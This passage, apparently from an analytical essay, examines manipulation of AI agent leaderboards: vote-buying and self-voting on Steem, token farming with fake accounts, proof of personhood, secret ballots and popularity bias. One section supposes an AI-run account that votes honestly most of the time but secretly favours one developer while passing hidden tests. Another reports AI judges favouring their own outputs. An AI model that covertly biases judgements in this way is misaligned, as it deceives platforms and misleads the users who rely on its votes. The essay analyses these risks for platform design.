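Here b is the weight of earlier votes, v is the voter's own weight, T is the final total and t is the post's age in minutes at the time of the vote. If a post ends with a total weight of 100, and we ignore the last term, which is a time penalty, a voter with a weight of 1 gets 10% of the voters' reward for voting first and about 0.5% for voting last. With the penalty, someone who voted after one minute kept only a thirtieth of their share, and the author received the rest.

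Steem was designed to reward people for finding good posts early, but its formula rewarded them for guessing what others would vote for. Voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared, too soon for anyone to have read it, and again at 1,803 seconds, just after the penalty for early votes ended. *Let's talk about voting bots* describes services in which one manager's bot voted on behalf of many users. The manager usually voted before most of those users and so collected a larger reward.

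Voting for one's own posts paid better still. A user with 1% of the active voting weight who voted only for their own posts would receive about 1% of the daily pool as both author and voter, or 538 STEEM (about $1,300 at 2018 prices). Voting only for other people's posts would earn the same user about 135 STEEM on average. Self-voting paid about four times as much, however bad the posts were. In simulations by Kiayias and colleagues, once the number of users promoting only their own posts passed a threshold, a few more severely damaged the ranking.

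Many authors also bought votes. They sent tokens to a "bid bot" with a link to a post, and the bot voted for it. Li and Palanisamy found this pattern in 2.9 million transfers, or 16.17% of the total. One account made 113,068 such sales and earned nearly $1 million. The bots got much of their voting weight by renting stake from large holders.

That 16% is a share of transfers. For rewards, the Steemit user paulag (2018) estimated in *STEEM's Bidbot Business Income Analysis 2018 YTD* that about 19.5% of all post rewards from January to mid-October 2018 ended up with bid-bot owners. The owners received 26.2% of the voters' rewards directly, and authors sent them payments equal to about 19% of authors' rewards. The estimate assumes that authors paid with tokens they had earned on the site, though some probably bought tokens elsewhere. *Bots* gives paulag's figure for all of 2018 as 19.1%.

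In *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*, Mishra found that authors who bought votes earned $29 a week more than those who didn't. The most productive authors gained the most, and the least productive may not have recovered what they paid. As more authors bought votes, the overall quality of contributions fell. The platform's market value fell too, though token prices can fall for many other reasons.

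### Steem's attempt at reform

In 2019 one of Steem's elected block producers wrote in *Hardfork 21* that "Bid bots pretty much rule the platform" and that few large holders were looking for good posts. Steem changed its rules that August. According to Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, voters' share of the rewards rose from 25% to 50%, and users could cast a few downvotes a day without reducing their own earnings. Posts that would have earned less than 20 STEEM under the old rules would now earn less, and posts above 20 STEEM would earn more.

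The new split reduced the advantage of self-voting from about fourfold to about twofold. Lower rewards for small posts also made it less profitable to spread self-votes over many of them. But a rule that favours large totals encourages people to concentrate their votes on the same posts, just as squared weights encourage them to pool their tokens. Critics also warned that bots would benefit from higher rewards for voting.

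The bots did badly at first. In October 2019, *NewSteem Onslaught Continues as Vote Sellers Capitulate* reported that nearly all bid bots had lost more than 90% of their income from selling votes. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, also found significant falls in bots' votes and in payments to them. But human votes, posts and comments fell too, and users more often downvoted people who had downvoted them. The study attributes these changes to the new downvotes, but the other rules changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

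Li, Xiao and colleagues found no significant change in the amount of stake that users lent to bots. *Checking in on STEEM's delegation bot holdings* (Palmer, 2025) reports that in February 2025, bots that vote with borrowed stake owned 4.49% of all staked STEEM but controlled 37.6%. Holders were still lending stake to bots instead of casting their own votes, even though one kind of vote-selling had become unprofitable.

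Hive, an offshoot of Steem, changed how it rewards early votes. Under the plan in *Curation*, everyone who voted in a post's first 24 hours would be treated alike, so a bot would gain nothing by voting before anyone could read the post. Hive dates its reform of voting rewards to 30 June 2021.

### What Steem's history implies for agents

On Steem, weighting votes by stake stopped people from multiplying their influence through fake accounts, but not from selling or renting it. Recall's backers could likewise sell their influence by taking payment to boost an agent. Recall also reduces the value of boost each day, which resembles Steem's reward for early votes. But the reduction works over days instead of seconds, so backers have time to look at an agent before they choose.

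Self-voting is less of a problem in trading contests than it was on Steem, where votes decided which posts earned rewards. On Recall, a developer gains nothing by boosting their own bad trading agent, because the trading result decides who wins. In a writing contest, however, a developer could bribe the human evaluators who choose the winner.

Agent rankings also have far fewer entries than a blogging site. Steemit's users judged a constant stream of new posts, and a few large votes could decide a post's reward. Arena collects thousands of votes on each model, so a small group of colluders has less effect. But Li and Palanisamy could find bought votes on Steem because the blockchain recorded both payments and votes. If an agent's developer paid Arena voters through a bank, outsiders would see no record.

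### Accounts that farm token giveaways

Some people create fake accounts to collect free tokens and don't care which agent wins. Suppose a platform gives $5 in tokens to every account that reaches a certain level of activity, and each account costs $1 to create and run. Someone with 1,000 accounts makes a profit of $4,000. To look active, the accounts have to vote or make forecasts. Random votes add noise to the ranking, while accounts that all follow one rule, such as always choosing the newest model, bias it.

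Recall's points programme probably attracted many fake accounts, but nobody has published how many of the accounts that received free tokens belonged to the same people.

Paying only for accurate forecasts would reduce farming but wouldn't end it. In Recall Predict, someone who always chose GPT-5 had about an 8% chance of getting six out of six forecasts right. With 1,000 accounts forecasting different pairings, that person would have about 80 perfect records without knowing anything about the rival models. If the platform rewards perfect records and never penalises bad ones, each extra account is another chance to earn a reward by luck.

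### Accounts run by AI

Language models make fake accounts harder to recognise, but the problem began on Steemit before the current models existed. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that users downvoted obvious spam, which encouraged more convincing bots, because posting bots earned rewards only if they wrote more meaningful posts and looked more like people.

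A current AI agent could open two bakery websites, test their order forms and write a sensible reason for its choice. It could vote honestly nearly all the time and favour one developer only in close contests. Hidden tests wouldn't detect this, because the agent would pass them more reliably than a careless person would.

Some AI-run accounts might judge well, but 1,000 accounts that use the same model provide much less information than 1,000 people, because the accounts share tastes and mistakes. They may also prefer answers written by that model, as Arena found with AI judges. There seems to be no published estimate of how many of Arena's votes come from AI-run accounts.

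### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one credential. A platform might check a government document, ask existing members to vouch for new ones, or use a biometric such as an iris scan, as the World project does. Reliable credentials would make one vote per person practical. They would also make square-root weights work better, because a holder would need the help of other real people to split a stake.

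But a real person can sell or rent a credential, or let an AI agent use it. Personhood checks also do little if each person can vote without limit. In the earlier Arena example, 30 accounts entering 50 battles a day could move a model from second place to first in a month. At $5 each, 30 rented credentials would cost $150. If each person were limited to five battles a day, the attacker would need 300 credentials, which would cost $1,500.

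The checks also exclude some honest voters. Some people lack suitable documents, and others won't give biometric data to a website just to compare two chatbots. If those people have different needs from everyone else, the checks make the ranking less representative while making it harder to manipulate.

### Ballots that voters can't prove

Another defence is to prevent voters from proving how they voted, so that a briber doesn't know whom to pay. MACI, a design for blockchain voting from 2019, does this in four steps:

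1. Each voter registers a digital key and uses it to send encrypted votes.
2. A voter can secretly replace the key, which cancels any later vote that uses the old one.
3. A voter who takes a bribe can show the briber a vote made with the old key, and the briber can't tell that it won't count.
4. A coordinator decrypts and counts the valid votes, then publishes a mathematical proof that the total is correct.

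The coordinator can't falsify the count, but can see how everyone voted and could tell a briber. A voter could also hand over their key before changing it, or let the briber watch them vote.

A briber could still promise to pay everyone if a certain agent wins, since that requires no proof of how anyone voted. But this gives each voter little reason to switch. If one vote has a 2% chance of deciding the result, a voter who switches for a promised 10 tokens gains only 0.2 tokens on average.

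Secret ballots also conflict with public rewards, because paying everyone who voted with the majority reveals how they voted. In the P+epsilon example, the developer could identify who voted for B by seeing who received nothing when A won. The platform would have to hide the payments too, but that would also hide the kind of evidence that exposed vote-selling on Steem.

### Detecting collusion

A platform can look for groups of accounts that agree unusually often, vote at the same times or receive money from the same source. But on a large site, even a very accurate test produces many false alarms. With 100,000 voters, there are about 5 billion pairs of accounts, so a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in a million will flag about 5,000 of them.

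The platform could give suspicious groups less weight instead of banning them, for example by counting ten accounts that always agree as one vote. This would remove 90% of the influence of ten colluding friends, but also 90% of the influence of the ten bakers who like plain websites. The friends could also avoid detection by voting differently from one another whenever their chosen agent was absent, while the bakers would have no reason to disguise their agreement.

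## Popularity bias

Ten accounts that always choose the same agent may be neither colluding nor sharing a taste. Their owners may just have heard of that agent, or seen that other people support it. Popularity bias is the tendency of a well-known or highly ranked agent to attract support for that reason alone. It has four causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Brand recognition | A bakery owner gives a dull website a high mark because a famous company's agent built it |
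| Copying earlier votes | An owner can't decide between two sites, sees that 80 of 100 people chose the left one, and chooses it too |
| Unequal exposure | A directory lists the most popular agent first, so most owners never try the others |
| Betting on other people's choices | A staker thinks a new agent is the best but backs the famous one, expecting everyone else to do so |

Popularity is some evidence of quality, since an agent with thousands of customers has had many chances to disappoint them. It becomes misleading when people add votes or stakes without any evidence of their own about the agent's quality.

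### What a famous name does to ratings

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people each used one of six models. Each person first read a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of them read about the model they were given. The others read about a stronger or weaker model from the same company, so someone could use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

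Before starting, people who had read about a stronger model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read about a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but remained. The name's effect is probably larger than this gap, because the people given flattering descriptions were using weaker models on average. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work.

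Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure users' expectations at least as much as the model. That conclusion is too strong for Arena, which hides models' names until people have voted. The experiment is better evidence of what would happen if Arena showed the names. Brand may also help explain why Recall's forecasters overrated GPT-5, though they may just have expected any new model to win.

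Names affect AI judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts, then judge all 30 with true names, false names and no names attached. Claude's pick for the best post was its own 60% of the time when its posts carried its name, but only 18% of the time when they carried Gemini's. Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved much less, by at most 12 points. The models are old and ten topics is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest shifts.

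The bias can also favour a family other than the judge's own. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, AI reviewers decided whether to merge a piece of work at once or test it first. One reviewer, Qwen3.6-27B, treated every Claude name more favourably than every Qwen name when the instructions were in English.

Hiding names may not be enough to make an AI judge fair. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions without seeing who wrote them, and favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this by about 8%. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference when names were hidden, but a clear shift when researchers attached names to identical material. The results may differ because that material contained few traces of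 any model's style, whereas a judge reading a medical answer can prefer its own way of writing without knowing whose it is.

People probably respond less strongly to such labels than AI judges do. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary passages, switching a text's label between "human" and "AI" moved people's choices by 13.7 points and AI models' choices by 34.3.

### The Music Lab experiment

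*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on copying. The researchers built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight groups and also showed them how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group's counts began at zero.

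A song's success varied widely across the eight groups, which suggests that it didn't depend only on quality. The songs that people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied the most in rank from group to group. Success was also more unequal in all eight groups than among the people who saw no counts.

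The researchers ran one version of the experiment with the songs placed at random in a grid and another with the songs listed in a column, the most downloaded at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were greater with the column. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but people also tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, so some of the increase may come from exposure instead of copying. Agent leaderboards usually have the same layout as the column, with the highest-ranked agents at the top.

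A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. With 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real over time for most songs, though not for the market as a whole.

Unlike songs, agents can have faults that are matters of fact. A bakery owner who tries a popular agent and gets a broken order form is unlikely to think well of it just because many people have downloaded it. Popularity probably sways users more when an agent's faults are hidden or when the question is one of taste.

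### One false up-vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether voters copy earlier votes on a real news site in *Social influence bias* (2013). Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 reader comments to receive one false up-vote, one false down-vote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference in later votes between the groups.

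A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. It raised the comment's final score by 25% on average, or about half a point, since the average score on the site was only 1.9. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* reports that these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which few comments did. False down-votes attracted some more down-votes but even more corrective up-votes, so they had no lasting effect on average.

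*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence that the up-vote worked by attracting friendlier voters rather than by changing people's minds. The same kinds of people voted, but a larger share of their votes were positive.

The 25% figure shouldn't be applied to agents. According to MIT News, the effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or IT, the topic closest to AI agents. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, also asked whether the asymmetry came from a generally positive mood on that site. One early vote also affects a model with thousands of votes much less than a comment with two.

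Visible vote totals also make manipulation harder to undo. If Arena finds a false vote, it can remove the vote's whole effect by deleting it. On a site that shows its totals, honest voters may already have copied the false vote, and their votes will remain after it is deleted.

### How a thousand votes can contain two opinions

Copying can mislead a crowd even when every voter is sensible. In a 1997 laboratory game by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, which the University of Virginia offers in a classroom version, people take turns guessing the contents of an urn. Each player sees a private clue and the earlier guesses, but not the earlier players' clues.

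Suppose 1,000 bakery owners vote in turn on agents A and B. B is better, but nobody knows it. Each owner runs one private test, which favours the better agent two times in three, and sees how everyone before them voted. The votes might go like this:

| Owner | Own test favours | What the owner can work out | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 test for A | A |
| 2 | A | 2 tests for A | A |
| 3 | B | 2 tests for A, 1 for B | A |
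| 4 | B | 2 tests for A, 1 for B | A |
| 5 to 1,000 | Mostly B | 2 tests for A, plus their own | A |

Owner 3 votes against their own test because the evidence they have is two to one for A. Owner 4 learns nothing from that vote, since owner 3 would have voted for A whatever their test had shown. Owner 4 and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as owner 3. Economists call this an information cascade. A wins by 1,000 votes to none, but those votes reflect the results of only two tests. Two such tests make it 80% likely that A is better, while 1,000 independent votes would justify certainty.

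If owners follow their own test whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade begins as soon as one agent is two votes ahead. On average that takes fewer than four votes, and the crowd settles on the worse agent one time in five. If all 1,000 owners had ignored each other's votes, B would have won with about 667. Owner 3 was still right to copy, because with two tests for A and one for B, A was twice as likely to be the better agent, but copying that is sensible for each voter makes the total unreliable for everyone who reads it later.

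*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, describes the result as a "complete blockage of learning". Cascades can also be fragile, and teaching notes from Dartmouth show that a single revealed clue may be enough to break one. For example, owner 51 might find that A's order form fails and post a recording of the test. If owner 52's own test also favours B, there are now two tests on each side, and owner 52 has no reason to follow the crowd. A platform that publishes evidence along with votes is therefore less likely to get stuck in a cascade.

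Real voters copy each other less consistently than this. The people who corrected false down-votes on the news site were not following the crowd, and some owners will trust their own test regardless of the vote total.

### Unequal exposure

An agent can also collect more support because more people encounter it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that four coding agents, Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot, account for more than 80% of adoption, and suggests that a few agents may eventually take most of the market. Downloads of add-on skills for agents are also uneven. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that web search skills averaged 1,268 downloads each, compared with 42 for skills that control local files. Neither finding proves bias, because the popular products may be better or meet a more common need.

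*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tried to separate popularity from quality. It found that on Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than two million AI models, 0.0015% of the models, or about 30, received 95% of the downloads. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) had earlier reported that 249 models received 80% of downloads. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods or concentration rose very quickly, but both show extreme concentration. Automated software also downloads the same models repeatedly, so download totals aren't a count of people's choices.

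Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models from four families, comparing only models of the same size and running cost. In every family, some little-used models beat the popular ones. The largest gap was in mathematics, where a little-used version of Mistral 7B scored 80.7% and the popular version 40.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 96.0% and 83.2%. More than 90% of these "hidden gems" had no published results for the skill they were good at, so users had little chance of finding them.

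Some of the smaller gains, such as 0.8 points on general tasks, could be luck, since the top score among several hundred models is usually partly due to chance. The winners in mathematics may also have trained on questions similar to those in the test. A company may reasonably prefer an official version to an unknown one that scores a few points higher. Still, luck can't explain a 40-point gap, and users who wanted a model for mathematics were missing much better ones.

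*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how early exposure could produce a lasting lead without brands or copying. Ten simulated users chose repeatedly among AI systems and returned more often to those that had given them correct answers. Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 51.6% of the questions in its first 100 rounds when it was present from the start, but 36.0% when it arrived halfway through, because users had already formed habits. It came first in both cases. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were very few simulated users and the late arrival also faced one more rival.

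Exposure does less harm on Arena because a Bradley-Terry score depends on a model's win rate rather than its number of wins. A model that appears twice as often gets about twice as many wins and twice as many losses. The extra appearances make its score more precise and, as Arena's critics point out, give its developer more data, but they do not raise the score. Downloads and stakes have no equivalent of a loss, so extra visitors can only add to them.

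### Betting on what others will choose

John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average. A reader who wants to win should pick the faces they expect others to pick, even if they prefer different ones. The other readers have the same incentive, so each reader tries to guess what the others will guess.

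Recall's original AgentRank design similarly invited users to back agents whose scores they expected to rise, and the score depended partly on how much stake an agent had. A user who expected others to back a famous agent had a reason to back it first, even if they thought a new one was better. Early backers were also to receive a larger share of the rewards, which gave users more reason to predict which agents others would back.

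Recall's boost rules counteract popularity bias, because backers of the same agent share a fixed prize. Suppose a famous agent has 60% of the boost and a new agent has 10%, but each can expect to earn 30% of the prize pool. A unit of boost then earns half the average reward on the famous agent and three times the average on the new one. Anyone who notices this can earn six times as much by backing the new agent.

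That correction depends on several conditions:

- Something other than popularity has to decide the winner. A trading return does. In a writing contest where the evaluators know the agents' names, they may favour the famous one, and backing it becomes the right bet.
- Fans can't hold too much of the boost, because nobody can bet against their favourite. If they alone have put 60% of all boost on an agent that deserves 30%, its share can't fall below 60%.
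- Backers have to want the reward. An agent's developer may care more about looking popular.
- Backers need some idea of where the crowd has gone, and early enough to act on it before their boost loses value.

The last condition creates a dilemma because informed backers can use visible totals to see which agents are overcrowded, but other backers can use them to choose whom to copy. Hiding the totals would stop the copying but also weaken the correction by informed backers. It is probably still worthwhile in trading contests, because informed backers can usually guess that a famous agent is crowded without seeing the exact number.

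### Recall's flywheel

Recall describes self-reinforcing popularity as an advantage. It says good AI attracts backing, which increases visibility and adoption, and calls this an "economic flywheel". When people stake on an agent, its certainty rises, which improves its position and brings it to the attention of more potential stakers.

When a platform lists agents by stake, an early lead can grow regardless of quality. Suppose two equally good agents start with stakes of 600 and 400 tokens. The platform lists the one with more stake first, and 70% of new stake goes to whichever agent is at the top. After another 10,000 tokens, the leader has 7,600 and the other has 3,400. If their starting stakes had been swapped, their final totals would have been swapped too. A visitor who saw only those totals would reasonably think the crowd had found a big difference in quality.

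Recall's rule that stake can "never override" performance doesn't prevent popularity bias, because it protects an agent's performance score but not its place in the list. Under the AgentRank design, certainty also depended on an agent's stake relative to that of other agents with the same skill. An agent's certainty could therefore fall when people staked on a rival, even though nobody had learned anything new about the first agent.

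Contest results limit the loop. If an agent keeps losing, its performance score will drop however much stake it has, just as the worst songs in the Music Lab rarely became hits. But short trading contests reveal differences in skill slowly, so the scores of many agents will stay close for a long time, and stake can easily decide how those agents rank.

The loop may help promising newcomers get noticed, as Recall hopes, but it will amplify early backers' bad picks as readily as their good ones. Recall could measure the problem by listing pairs of similar agents in random order and checking how much more stake the one listed first attracts. Nobody seems to have published such a test, or a breakdown of how Recall's stakes are divided among agents.

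### Which designs are exposed

| Design | Does the judge see names? | Does the judge see earlier support? | Who chooses which agents the judge sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's paired votes | Only after voting | Not for the answers being compared | Arena |
| Arena's agent sessions | No | No | Arena, at random |
| Recall's boost | Yes | Yes, if totals are public | The backer |
| Directory with download or follower counts | Yes | Yes | The user, usually from a sorted list |

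*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that blind voting keeps Arena's voters from judging a model by its reputation. It also keeps voters from copying each other, except for fans who recognise a model's style and know its place on the public leaderboard. Arena has no prize for predicting the majority, so voters have no financial reason to guess what others think.

A directory that shows follower counts has almost no protection against popularity bias. People see each agent's name and follower count, usually in a list sorted by that count, so each new follower makes the next one more likely.

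### Remedies

The simplest way to reduce copying is to delay showing the vote totals. In 2013 Reddit let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set time, to reduce what it called bandwagon voting. An agent platform could hide totals until enough people had voted independently. In the bakery example, the cascade picks the better agent 80% of the time. If the platform hid the first 21 votes, a majority of them would favour the better agent about 94% of the time, and with 101 votes, over 99%. The first visitors would get no guidance, but this matters little on a site with many users.

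A leaderboard could reduce the advantage of being at the top by shuffling agents with overlapping margins of error each time someone opens the page, as the Music Lab did with its grid. People would still see the scores, but a meaningless lead of a few points would no longer bring an agent most of the visitors.

Hiding names is harder on a staking platform, because backers need to know an agent's record. The platform could show past results under a temporary number, but developers who wanted support would soon announce which number was theirs. Where names have to be visible, Morabito and colleagues suggest asking people what they expect before they use a system and taking the answers into account. This would show which high ratings came with high expectations, but it wouldn't prove those expectations wrong, since a good reputation is sometimes deserved.

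The best remedy for unequal exposure is to guarantee every new entrant a trial. Kahana and colleagues give every model a few test questions, keep the best 100 models, and use the remaining questions to tell those apart. All the models still being compared answer the same questions, so none benefits from an easy set. With an average of 50 questions per model, the method typically found one of the best three or four models in a family of hundreds. With ten, it usually found one of the best 15 or so, which was still better than the most popular model.

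A platform could do the same with users' jobs. Giving 100 new agents 50 jobs each would take 5,000 jobs, or about 3% of the agent tasks that Arena counted in one week of 2026. Fifty yes-or-no verdicts have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the platform could remove the worst agents but not rank the good ones. In practice, it would need more than 5,000 jobs, because many users leave without giving a verdict. It would also have to limit how many agents each developer could enter, or guaranteed trials would give developers another reason to submit copies.
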